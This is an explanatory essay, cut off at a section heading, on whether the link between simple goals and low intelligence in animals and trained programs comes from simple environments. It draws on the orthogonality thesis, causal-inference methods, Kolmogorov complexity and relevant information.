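# Simple goals or simple environments? A confound in the evidence on agent intelligence

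## The apparent link between simple goals and low intelligence

Among the agents that people know best, simple goals and low intelligence tend to go together. A dog is smarter than a paramecium, a single-celled organism, and a person is smarter than a dog. Their goals seem to grow more complex in the same order. The paramecium's behaviour serves little besides feeding, reproduction and avoiding harm. A dog also seeks play and the company of particular people. Humans want things that no dog could represent, and a mathematician may spend years on a theorem whose statement most other humans could not follow.

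Machines seem to fit the same pattern. A program that has learned to collect points in a toy video game has a goal that can be stated in one line, and it usually performs badly at anything outside that game.

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that because simple goals and low intelligence go together in the agents observed so far, a highly intelligent machine with one narrow goal is unlikely. Others reply that this pattern is irrelevant because nothing rules such a machine out. Still others argue that agents' goals tend to become simpler as their intelligence grows. But most agents with simple goals also live in simple surroundings, or learned everything they know there, so their low intelligence may come from their surroundings rather than their goals.

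### Goals, objectives, environments and intelligence

An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings in a way that favours some results over others. Animals, people and some computer programs are agents, whether or not they are conscious. An agent's goal is the result its behaviour serves to bring about. Observers usually infer goals from persistence. If a dog walks round a chair that blocks its way to the food bowl, its goal is more likely to be the food than the original path.

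A simple goal is one that takes little information to state, even if it is hard, ambitious or slow to satisfy. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is a short instruction, yet no number of paperclips would complete it. Arranging a room to suit a grandmother's taste takes an afternoon, but it is a complex goal because a full description of her taste could run to many pages.

An objective is a score that training or selection applies to an agent from outside. For animals the objective is reproductive fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants. For a trained program it is whatever number the programmers chose to reward. The agent does not necessarily want what the score measures. A dog wants food and company, and has no idea of fitness. Natural selection has applied much the same objective to paramecia, dogs and people, yet their goals differ enormously. Anyone who infers an agent's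 goal from its objective is therefore assuming that the agent wants what the score measures.

An agent's environment is everything outside it that affects the results of its actions. For an animal, this is its niche, including food, weather, predators and other members of its species. For a trained program, it is the world or data used to train it, which may be a grid of a few dozen squares.

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. By this definition, a program that plays excellent chess and can do nothing else is highly skilled but not very intelligent. An agent that has faced only one kind of situation is hard to assess because nobody has seen how it handles others.

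Many of the agents in this debate were trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. The program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes actions that led to more total reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Some programs also learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from a given situation. The reward is an objective in the sense above, but the finished program may or may not have it as its goal.

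The difference between the two broad kinds of reinforcement learning, model-based and model-free, bears on why game-playing agents seem so limited. A model-based agent plans by searching a model of how its world works. If the reward changes, it can in principle keep the model and plan again. A model-free agent learns its policy or value function directly from the reward and has no separate model to reuse. *orthogonality is expensive*, a forum summary of an essay by the writer beren, points out that a policy which is optimal under one reward may do very poorly under another. Beren's explanation is that developers often prefer model-free agents anyway because they need less computation. Once trained, a model-free agent picks each action in a single quick computation, where a planner would have to search. It can also ignore any feature of the environment that doesn't affect its reward.

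There is real reason to suspect the goal, because an agent with a simple reward can leave most of a rich world unlearned and will then do badly when tested on the rest. A toy game, however, contains little that an agent could leave unlearned. The summary reports no experiment that would separate the effect of a simple goal from that of a simple environment. One commenter on the summary holds that goals and ability at tasks are highly correlated in deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and suggests that an agent might have to give up part of its original goal to become smarter. The commenter offers no measurements, so the comment is a fair record of how the pattern strikes people but weak support for any explanation of it.

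It also matters whether one is judging a trained agent or the learning algorithm that produced it. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a 2021 blog post, discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. A copy of AlphaZero trained on chess plays chess, but the learning algorithm could learn any board game, so it is much more general than any one of its products. Video games were "a really different problem" at the time. Yet the objectives "win the game" and "raise the score" are about equally short, and the environment changes more than the objective between a board game and a video game. This evidence is only suggestive, because board games and video games differ in many ways at once.

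### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement about how goals and intelligence relate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom gives deliberately odd examples, such as an artificial intelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating digits of pi for ever.

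Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is close to the definition above. It does not depend on whether the ends are sensible. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will happen on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner, efficiently scheduling all his painful dental work for Tuesdays.

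The main argument for the thesis is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which wealthy aliens offer to pay people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People could easily work out how to make a great many. They would still eat and sleep, and they would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips. This reasoning concerns only matters of fact, such as how many paperclips a plan would yield. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore reason the same way without being paid.

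Arbital separates a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that at least one possible agent pursues paperclips well. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that designing it involves no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. The strong form would be false if, for instance, an agent could keep such a goal only by not being intelligent enough to see that it was pointless.

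One of Bostrom's qualifications applies directly to the paramecium. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take up memory. For an agent to really have a set of goals, those goals may also need to be connected to its decisions, which takes processing power.

This qualification explains part of the pattern without reference to the environment. Unintelligent agents with complex goals and very intelligent agents with simple goals are both rare among familiar agents. Limits on memory can explain the first gap but not the second, since a mind with room for a complex goal also has room for a simple one. Yet the second gap is the one that matters for predictions about narrow-minded machines. A person could accept that intelligence and complexity of goals rise together from paramecium to dog to human, attribute this to the demands that complex goals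 make on a mind, and learn nothing from it about whether a very capable mind might want only paperclips.

### Possible combinations and likely ones

"Orthogonal" means "at right angles", and Bostrom asks the reader to picture intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. The axes can be at right angles even when the points plotted on them fall along a slanted line. Height and weight have separate axes on a doctor's chart, for example, but tall people still tend to be heavier. The thesis is about which positions on the graph agents could occupy, while the pattern in animals and trained programs shows only which positions they have occupied so far.

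Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine some chosen goal. Arbital says the thesis asserts that at least one suitable agent exists in the whole space of designs. Some designs may still be a poor fit for some goals.

Readers have often taken the orthogonality thesis to mean more than it states. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, separates three claims that people confuse. The weakest is that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in theory. A stronger one is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly to humans. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost entirely independent, so we could infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. The essay objects that arguments for the first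 claim barely support the other two.

Its author also tried to find out how common the confusion is. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 picked answers about theoretical possibility. Both samples were small, the first question was ambiguous, and an early comment may have influenced answers to the second. The author estimates that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists familiar with the thesis read it as a claim of independence.

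A survey of known agents can bear on whether a highly intelligent agent with a simple goal is likely, but it cannot show that such an agent is impossible. Even if biologists and computer scientists found none among all the agents they had studied, a design that nobody has tried might still combine the two. At most, if none turned up over a long time and under very varied conditions, someone might suspect an undiscovered law that ties intelligence to motivation. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* allows that such a law could exist, but finding it would take a theory of how minds work, which a longer list of agents would not supply.

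A claim about likelihood, by contrast, is about how often a combination occurs, so a count is the right kind of evidence if the agents counted arose in roughly the same way as the agents being predicted. That condition is hard to meet. Every animal on the list descends from the same early life on Earth, so paramecia, dogs and humans are not three independent trials. The essay notes that this shared origin supports two opposite inferences. Intelligence from another source might come with quite different goals, or intelligence might arise only by something like the route evolution took, and so come with similar goals.

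Bostrom makes one claim about likelihood in passing, that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The essay fairly treats this as a claim that goals and artificial minds are related after all. If he is right, the pattern in designed agents could be very different from the pattern in evolved ones, and a count of animals would be a poor guide to the designed ones.

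### Few goals in an undemanding niche

Even a count of the right agents would not establish the cause of the pattern. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because older children have bigger feet and have also had more lessons. Age is a confounder here, a third factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Similarly, an agent's environment may influence both its goals and its intelligence.

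*All of greatBigDot's Comments + Replies*, a collection of a forum user's posts, quotes a passage on chemotaxis, in which the bacterium *E. coli* swims along a gradient of sugar with the help of a molecule inside the cell. The molecule's concentration roughly tracks how fast the sugar outside is rising or falling. This tells the cell little more than whether conditions are getting better or worse, but that is often enough for finding sugar. The bacterium has few goals, and it also appears to live in a niche where a short rule of behaviour will keep it fed.

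The dog has more goals than the bacterium, and it lives among people and other dogs who respond to what it does, remember it, and sometimes hide the food. It is also far more intelligent. Because its goals and surroundings both differ from the bacterium's, we can't tell from this comparison which difference accounts for the gap in intelligence. The bacterium's lack of a brain doesn't settle the question, because we would still have to explain why bacteria have gone billions of years without evolving anything like one.

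It would be more informative to study a creature with the bacterium's few goals in a place where sugar was scarce, guarded and never in the same spot twice, or one with a dog's range of goals in a uniform broth. If the first remained as limited as *E. coli*, that would suggest the goals were responsible, and if it became clever, that would suggest the niche was. The bacterium and the dog are neither of these cases, so comparing them doesn't show whether the bacterium's limits come from its few goals or its undemanding niche.

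## How a simple environment could produce the link by itself

The bacterium's undemanding niche could account for both its few goals and its low intelligence, even if neither affects the other. But goals might also affect intelligence, intelligence might affect goals, or goals might affect where an agent lives and so how intelligent it becomes. Several of these could operate at once in the same animal or program. The effect of changing an agent's goal would depend on which of them are at work.

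### Four causal routes

If the environment is a confounder, it affects both the agent's goals and its intelligence. A cell floating in sugary water gains nothing from an interest in anything but sugar. It also gains nothing from a brain, which takes energy to grow and run, so neither would tend to evolve. Similarly, a program that learns on a small grid can end up with simple goals and little intelligence, because the grid contains little for a programmer to reward beyond reaching a certain square, and little to learn.

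This association would still be useful for prediction, like the link between children's foot size and their reading ability. A biologist could guess a new microbe's intelligence from its goals and usually be right, although giving the microbe more goals wouldn't make it more intelligent.

A goal can also affect intelligence directly. Bostrom observes that which mental abilities are useful to an agent depends on its final goals as well as its situation, and that an agent may prefer less intelligence if intelligence takes up time, effort or memory. An agent whose goal needs little thought would then have little reason to become smarter. But a simple goal can still need a lot of thought. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible could use any amount of ability, so the direct effect would have to depend on how much ability a goal demands rather than how long the goal takes to state.

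Selection might strengthen the link over generations. The online essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that when agents compete in rich environments, those whose goals lead them to learn more and keep their options open have an advantage. Agents with other goals could exist, but fewer would last. Because the argument is about rich environments, it is consistent with goals affecting intelligence in a complex world but not in a simple one.

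If the environment is a mediator, an agent's goal affects which environment it ends up in, and that environment affects its intelligence. In Bostrom's example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Pursuing its goal brings it to a place where it needs to process less information, and a specialised diet might lead a whole lineage of animals into a similarly undemanding environment. The sea squirt is only an illustration, since a fixed programme of development might cause both the settling and the loss of brain tissue.

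In reverse causation, intelligence affects which goals an agent has. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid places that are too hot or too cold, but it can't want a job because it has no concept of one. Bostrom's point that complex motivations take up memory also concerns this effect of intelligence on goals. *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook (Hernán and Robins, 2020), describes a medical parallel in which people in the early stages of an undiagnosed disease exercise less. Anyone who didn't know about the disease might conclude that lack of exercise had made them ill.

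*The obliqueness thesis*, another online essay, argues more generally that in a complex environment, perfectly consistent preferences take more computation than a limited agent can do, so agents of low intelligence tend to have different kinds of values from very intelligent ones. If so, intelligence does affect goals, but perhaps not in the direction the pattern requires, because a jumble of inconsistent wants can take more information to describe than one consistent goal.

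### An example with 100 agents

Suppose someone measures the intelligence of 100 invented agents on a scale from 0 to 100. Half have simple goals and half have complex ones. Intelligence depends only on the environment, and is 20 in every simple environment and 80 in every complex one.

| | Simple environment | Complex environment | Average intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple goal | 40 agents, each scoring 20 | 10 agents, each scoring 80 | 32 |
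| Complex goal | 10 agents, each scoring 20 | 40 agents, each scoring 80 | 68 |

Agents with simple goals and agents with complex goals both score 20 in simple environments and 80 in complex ones. But 80 per cent of the agents with complex goals are in complex environments, compared with 20 per cent of those with simple goals. The agents with simple goals therefore average (40 × 20 + 10 × 80) ÷ 50 = 32, and those with complex goals average (10 × 20 + 40 × 80) ÷ 50 = 68. The difference in environments accounts for the whole 36-point gap, but an observer who knew only the goals and the scores might easily conclude that simple goals hold agents back.

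If a complex goal now adds 10 points in either environment, agents with complex goals score 30 in simple environments and 90 in complex ones, and their average rises to 78. The raw gap is then 46 points, but the goal's direct effect, which is the gap within each environment, is only 10. The raw gap therefore overstates the direct effect by a factor of more than four.

Given the argument from selection, the bonus might also depend on the environment. If a complex goal added 10 points only in a complex environment, the raw gap would be 44 points and the gap within simple environments would be zero. Someone who studied agents only in simple environments would correctly find that goals made no difference there, but would be wrong to assume the same of complex environments.

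### When to adjust for the environment

Comparing agents only with others in the same environment adjusts for the environment, which is the right thing to do if the environment is a confounder. Hernán and Robins explain why in terms of a "backdoor path", which here leads from the goal back to the environment and then forward to intelligence. This path produces an association between the goal and intelligence even if the goal has no effect, and holding the environment fixed blocks it. Any remaining association is due to the goal, provided that the goal and intelligence have no other shared cause, such as the size of an animal's body or of a program's computing budget.

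Suppose instead that the 100 agents found their own environments, that their goals influenced where they went, and that the counts and scores were the same as in the table. A complex goal now raises an agent's chance of ending up in a complex environment from 20 to 80 per cent, and a complex environment adds 60 points, so a complex goal adds 0.6 × 60 = 36 points on average. This is the goal's total effect, and the raw gap measures it correctly. Adjusting for the environment would leave only the direct effect, which is zero, so it would be a mistake for anyone who wanted the total effect. If complex goals also added 10 points directly, the total effect would be 46 points and the direct effect 10.

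*Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a guide for physics education researchers, contains a similar calculation. A direct effect of 0.35 and an indirect effect of 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 add up to a total effect of 0.48. An analyst who controls for the mediator finds only the 0.35.

Whether to measure the total or the direct effect depends on the question. Many studies of education and happiness adjust for income, occupation and marital status, as *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) points out. If education makes people happier partly by raising their incomes, these studies leave out that part of the effect, which is unhelpful to someone deciding whether to go to university. Similarly, the total effect of a goal is more useful for agents that will find their own niches, while the direct effect is more useful if someone else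 decides where an agent will operate.

The scores alone can't show whether the environment is a confounder or a mediator, since the 100 agents produce the same table either way. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) demonstrates this difficulty with four simulated datasets. In each one, an unadjusted analysis gives an effect of 1, and the supposed cause has a correlation of 0.7 with a third factor. The true effect is 0.5 when the third factor is a confounder, but when it is a mediator, the total effect is 1 and the direct effect is zero.

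In another of their data sets, the third factor is a collider, meaning that both the supposed cause and the outcome affect it. The true effect is 1, but adjusting for the collider cuts the estimate to 0.55. An agent's environment could be a collider too. If an animal's goals influence where it settles, and clever animals can survive in places where others can't, then comparing animals within one habitat could give the wrong answer about how goals affect intelligence.

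Over many generations, the environment may be both a confounder and a mediator. A lineage's goals influence where it lives, and where it lives influences its later goals and its intelligence. Hernán and Robins use an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV to show how badly ordinary adjustment can fail in such cases. Doctors can treat each patient at two points, and the treatment has no effect on eventual health. The chance of getting the second treatment depends on a blood count that the first treatment tends to improve. Patients who had both treatments score 13.3 points lower on a health scale than those who had neither. Even when the analysis adjusts for this by comparing patients with similar blood counts, the treated patients still appear 8 points worse off.

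The remaining error arises because patients whose count is low despite early treatment tend to have more severely damaged immune systems. Similarly, a lineage that stayed in a simple niche despite complex goals may have had some other handicap, such as a body too small to support a large brain. Hernán and Robins describe other methods that can handle this kind of feedback. To use them here, a biologist would need to know a lineage's goals, niche and intelligence at each stage, but fossils preserve very little about goals.

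### Empty cells

The 20 agents in the mixed cells of the table, which have simple goals in complex environments or complex goals in simple ones, make it possible to separate the effects of goal and environment. Without them, only two groups remain. In the version with the 10-point bonus, agents with simple goals in simple environments score 20, and those with complex goals in complex environments score 90. The environment accounts for 60 of the 70 points between them and the goal for 10, but these two scores would be unchanged if the environment accounted for all 70, or if the goal did. They would also be unchanged if a complex goal lowered intelligence by 20 points while a complex environment raised it by 90, or if neither had any effect without the other.

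No analysis of the scores can distinguish between these explanations, even with more agents of the same two kinds. The gap has also grown from 46 points to 70. The link between simple goals and low intelligence therefore looks strongest when goals and environments match perfectly, which is also when the scores provide the least evidence about its cause.

The condition that fails here is what statisticians call positivity, which requires each kind of goal to have some chance of occurring in each environment. Hernán and Robins give the example of doctors who transplant a heart into every patient in critical condition. The doctors' records would include no critical patients without a transplant, so nobody could learn from them how such patients would have fared.

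A combination can be missing from a sample because it is impossible or by chance. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) distinguishes the two cases, and *Positivity* (2022) includes a small dataset that fits either explanation. Likewise, if a survey of agents included none with a simple goal in a complex world, that might be because such agents can't exist, because evolution rarely produces them, or because nobody has built one yet.

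Analysts can fill an empty cell only by making an assumption. If no man of a certain age had received a treatment, for example, they might assume that its effect changes steadily with age and estimate it from treated men who were younger and older. For agents, this would mean finding environments of medium complexity in which both kinds of goal occur, and extending the results to the simplest and most complex environments. The estimate would be wrong if goals mattered only above some level of complexity.

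Surgery is a harder case because patients rarely undergo it without anaesthesia. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) separates the effects of the two using assumptions about the pathways through which each one acts. One version of the method, for less extreme cases, assumes that one cause affects the outcome only through an intermediate step that the other cause does not affect. This assumption would be hard to justify for goals and environments. Even if an environment affects intelligence only through the variety of situations an agent meets, the agent's goal also affects that variety, since the agent seeks out some situations and avoids others.

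### Observations that would tell the routes apart

An experimenter who could change one thing at a time could tell the routes apart much more easily. The table gives the results to expect from each route if it operated alone and selection or training had enough time to respond.

| Route | Change only the environment | Change the goal and hold the environment fixed | Change the goal and let the agent move | Raise only intelligence |
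|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment shapes both goals and intelligence | Goals and intelligence both change | Intelligence stays the same | Intelligence stays the same | Goals stay the same |
| Goal affects intelligence directly | Neither changes | Intelligence changes | Intelligence changes | Goals stay the same |
| Goal leads the agent into an environment, which affects its intelligence | Intelligence changes but goals don't | Intelligence stays the same | The agent moves, and then its intelligence changes | Goals stay the same |
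| Intelligence limits goals | Neither changes | Intelligence stays the same | Intelligence stays the same | More complex goals become possible |

The most direct test of whether a simple goal itself limits intelligence is to change the goal while holding the environment fixed. But "changing the goal" can describe more than one experiment. Hernán and Robins raise a similar problem about weight. They imagine a man who gains 20 kilograms by exercising less and dies of a heart attack, but who would have lived if he had gained the same weight by eating more. Gaining 20 kilograms therefore has no single effect for an experiment to measure. Similarly, a programmer might give a program a new reward and retrain it from scratch, in which case it would probably visit different situations and learn different things. Or the programmer might change the goal of a finished planner without changing its model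 of the world. These two changes could affect intelligence quite differently.

Counting agents can still help where experiments are impossible. For example, a shortage of highly intelligent agents with simple goals would be evidence for an explanation other than reverse causation, because reverse causation limits only complex goals.

The order of events also helps, because a cause must come before its effect. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues found that adjusting for the third factor, measured before the supposed cause, gave the correct total effect in three of their four datasets. For an animal lineage, this would mean adjusting for the environment it lived in before it acquired its present goals.

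Biologists have used the family tree of birds to work out such sequences, with brain size relative to body size as a rough stand-in for intelligence. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (Sayol, Downing and colleagues, 2018) found that island birds have larger brains than their closest mainland relatives. Large-brained birds might have been better at colonising islands, or brains might have grown after the birds arrived. When the researchers reconstructed the birds' ancestors, those that colonised islands had brains no larger than those that didn't, but their descendants had larger ones. This suggests that the birds settled on islands before their brains grew.

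*Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero, 2017) reports that larger brains had often evolved before birds moved into highly variable habitats, and made it easier for them to move in. So the environment may shape intelligence, or intelligence may affect which environments animals move into, depending on the habitat. To test whether goals lead animals into simple niches, biologists would also need to find out whether the animals' goals changed before they moved.

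## Measuring the simplicity of a goal apart from that of its environment

In the table of 100 invented agents, every goal and environment was already labelled as simple or complex. With real agents, somebody has to assign the labels. If the person scoring a goal unknowingly counts part of the environment as part of the goal, goals and environments will seem to match more often than they do.

### Four meanings of "simple goal"

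People call a goal simple if it is short to state, limited in scope, or quick to satisfy, or if the agent has few other goals. Goals often have some of these properties but not others.

| Goal | Short to state | Few goals | Limited in scope | Quickly satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Yes | Yes | No | Never |
| Make ten paperclips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep one lighthouse lit for a century | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
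| Arrange a room to a grandmother's taste | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dog's wants, such as food, play and company | Each one, roughly | No | Yes | Yes, but they return |

A paramecium can often satisfy its wants within minutes, while more ability would always help the paperclip machine. Their goals are therefore simple in different senses.

Limits on scope can also be less firm than they look. An agent told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain of its count, so it might go on checking forever. A deadline helps, because an agent told to make a million paperclips by midnight can do nothing more toward that goal after midnight.

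The number of goals an agent has depends on how an observer divides them up. A dog that wants food, play and company could be said to have three goals, or a single goal of having a good day. A full description has to mention all three wants either way, so its length hardly changes. The length of a description is therefore easier to compare across agents than the number of goals.

### Description length

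The standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of symbols and then halts. A string of a million ones has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. The digits of pi look as random as the coin tosses, but a short program can compute them.

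To measure a goal in this way, it has to be written as a program that takes in a description of an outcome and returns a score. The program for "make as many paperclips as possible" is longer than the phrase suggests, because it must specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper, and clips in a computer simulation. English speakers fill in most of these details from what they already know.

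The choice of programming language also affects the result. For any two languages, the complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, someone could design a language in which a single "0" stands for something very complicated. A difference of a few bits between two goals therefore means little, although in any ordinary language a table of a million unrelated rewards will be longer than a rule that fits on a page.

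A related measure, conditional complexity, helps to separate a goal from its environment. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs one string when given another as input. When the input is a full description of the environment, a goal's conditional complexity is the number of extra bits needed to specify the goal. If that description already includes paperclips, a program needs few bits to refer to them. Picking out one target square takes six bits on a grid of 64 squares and about 20 bits on a grid of a million. So the description of this goal gets longer as the grid grows, but far more slowly than the number of squares.

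### Why a simple goal can need a complex policy

An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can also take the form of a program. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves that the shortest best policy is never much longer than the shortest description of the environment and the reward together. In symbols, with *K* for Kolmogorov complexity,

*K*(best policy) ≤ *K*(environment and reward) + *K*(*t*) + *c*,

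where *t* is the number of steps the agent has and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the environment.

The proof constructs such a policy by taking the shortest description of the environment and the reward, then adding instructions to simulate every possible policy for *t* steps, total the rewards and choose a policy with the highest total. These instructions are the same for every environment, so their length accounts for *c*. Specifying *t* adds little, since even a million takes only about 20 bits. The proof assumes that a computer can simulate the environment, including any other agents in it, such as an opponent in a game.

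Suppose a reward takes 20 bits to describe and an environment takes 500. Some best policy then takes at most about 520 bits, plus the small terms. With the same reward in a million-bit environment, the limit rises to just over a million bits. A simple goal is therefore guaranteed to have a simple best policy only if the environment is also simple.

It may still do so, because the result sets only an upper limit. Hernández-Orallo imagines an environment that produces an endless patternless stream of symbols and rewards the agent for copying each one. The environment is extremely complex, but the best policy is trivial. Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* mentions a real case from cricket, in which a fielder watches the ball's angle above the horizon and runs so that the tangent of this angle rises at a steady rate. This is enough to reach the ball before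 it lands, without any theory of its flight.

A short policy can also be very intelligent. The policy in Hernández-Orallo's proof considers every possible course of action and chooses the best, so with unlimited computing power it would be unbeatable at any game that a player can always win. The proof therefore shows how little an agent needs to store in a simple environment, but not how much thinking it needs to do.

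### Short rules and hard games

The board game Go shows that a program can need little storage but a great deal of computation. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the mathematics of games, sums up the rules of Go in three points. Players take turns to place a stone or pass, stones that the opponent has completely surrounded come off the board, and players may not repeat an earlier position. The goal is to finish with the higher score. A program that searched every line of play would be short, but no computer could finish running it on a full-sized board.

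Computer scientists study how hard such a game is by measuring how quickly the work of solving it grows with the size of the board. Bläser and Czerner (2026) review earlier results in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*. Under Japanese rules, which ban only the immediate recapture that would repeat a position, deciding who wins with best play is "complete for exponential time". This means that for any method, the time needed for the hardest positions grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. Chinese rules forbid repeating any earlier position. Bläser and Czerner prove that the problem is then complete for exponential space, an even harder class, if the input includes a compact record of the positions already played. It is not yet known whether this also holds without that record.

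Small changes to a game's rules can greatly change its difficulty. In draughts with a rule that declares a draw after a long stretch without progress, the memory needed to solve the game grows at most polynomially with the size of the board. Removing that rule makes the game complete for exponential time, and replacing it with a ban on repeated positions makes the game complete for exponential space. Each rule takes only a line or two to state, and the players' goal in all three versions is to win.

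These results concern the hardest positions on boards of every size, so they don't show how much thought an ordinary game requires. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, plays far better than people, even though it hasn't solved the games. Finzi and colleagues note that its learning algorithm and the rules of its games are simple to describe, while its trained networks are large. The networks contain hardly any information beyond the rules and the algorithm that produced them, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

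Finzi and colleagues think this misses what AlphaZero has learned. They propose a measure called epiplexity. Among the models of some data that run within a given limit on computing time, they find the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Epiplexity is the length of that model. An agent with limited computing time may therefore need a lot of learned structure even if its goal and the rules of its world are short.

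Hernández-Orallo makes a similar concession about chess. A player who knows the rules and the opponent's moves still has to compute what to do, and the limit on policy length can fail if the measure of complexity includes running time. His later paper *Stochastic Tasks* (2015) measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the number of computing steps it requires. With base-two logarithms, doubling the number of steps makes a task one unit harder.

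"Simple environment" is therefore ambiguous too. Go and a grid of a few dozen squares both have short rules, but a great deal of thought improves an agent's results only in Go. If agents trained on small grids seem unintelligent, the reason may be that their environments require little thought rather than that the rules are short.

### Relevant information

Another way to measure what an environment demands is by how much an agent must know about its situation. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues call this amount relevant information in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*. Salge and Polani (2014) define it in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information* as the least information an agent needs to reach a given level of success.

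The unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If *S* is the agent's situation and *A* is its action, the information that the action carries about the situation is

*I*(*S*;*A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*S*).

Here *H*(*A*) is an observer's uncertainty about the action before learning the situation, and *H*(*A*|*S*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Relevant information is the smallest value of *I*(*S*;*A*) among policies that achieve the required average success.

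Suppose an agent is somewhere in a corridor with food at the right-hand end. The best move is always to the right, so an observer has no uncertainty about the action, and the relevant information is 0 bits. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) compares this behaviour to following a fixed compass bearing. Once the agent has its direction, it needs no more information about where it is.

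Now suppose the agent has the same goal but stands at a crossroads next to one of four equally likely landmarks, each of which means that the food lies in a different direction. Seeing the landmark removes all of an observer's log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the best move, so the relevant information is 2 bits. An agent that ignored the landmarks and always went right would use 0 bits and still find the food a quarter of the time.

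The last case replaces the food with a long and arbitrary table of rewards. The agent starts at random in one of 1,000 places and makes a single move. Moving right earns between 1 and 1,024 points, with the number set separately for each place, and any other move earns nothing. Each number takes 10 bits to state, so the whole table takes about 10,000 bits. Yet the best move is always right, so the relevant information is again 0 bits.

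The goal of reaching food needs 0 bits in the corridor and 2 bits at the crossroads, although the goal itself hasn't changed. The reward table takes thousands of bits to state and needs no more knowledge than the corridor does. A goal's length is therefore a poor guide to what the agent must know. The environment alone is a poor guide too, because an agent at the crossroads that wanted only to keep moving could ignore the landmarks. The demand comes from the effective environment, the part that makes a difference to whether the agent achieves its goal. (Some trained agents learn models that keep only what their goal needs.)

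Polani and colleagues calculated relevant information for a more lifelike problem. A colony of fewer than 100 cells has to reach a certain size before it can reproduce. At each step it may invest some of its cells in growth. The invested cells either double in number, with a chance of less than half, or die. The remaining cells shrink in number at a fixed rate. The best policy needs 3.70 bits of information about the colony's size with no shrinkage, 5.36 bits at a rate of 10 per cent and 4.84 bits at 50 per cent. The goal is the same in all three cases, but the information needed changes with the environment and doesn't always increase as the environment gets harsher.

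At the 50 per cent rate, the best policy leads to reproduction about 28 per cent of the time on average, but a policy that succeeds about 27 per cent of the time needs only 1.73 bits. An organism could therefore do almost as well as possible while ignoring most of the information the best policy uses. Polani and colleagues explain why with a quiz show in which a prize of 100,000 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. A contestant needs 1 bit to choose correctly if the other door hides nothing, but almost no information if it hides 99,999 and the contestant will accept a trivial loss.

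The measure leaves out the work of finding information. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, an agent looks for treasure in one of ten places. Going straight to it would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, but looking in one place at random provides only about 0.47 bits. An agent that remembers where it has looked finds the treasure in 5.5 turns on average, while one that searches at random takes 10. Relevant information is the same for both agents, so it doesn't reflect the advantage of memory.

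It also leaves out computation. A player on a standard Go board has at most 362 options, counting a pass, so the best move carries at most about 8.5 bits of information about the position. The player can see the whole position, and the hard part is working out which move is best.

### Grading environments by the policies they demand

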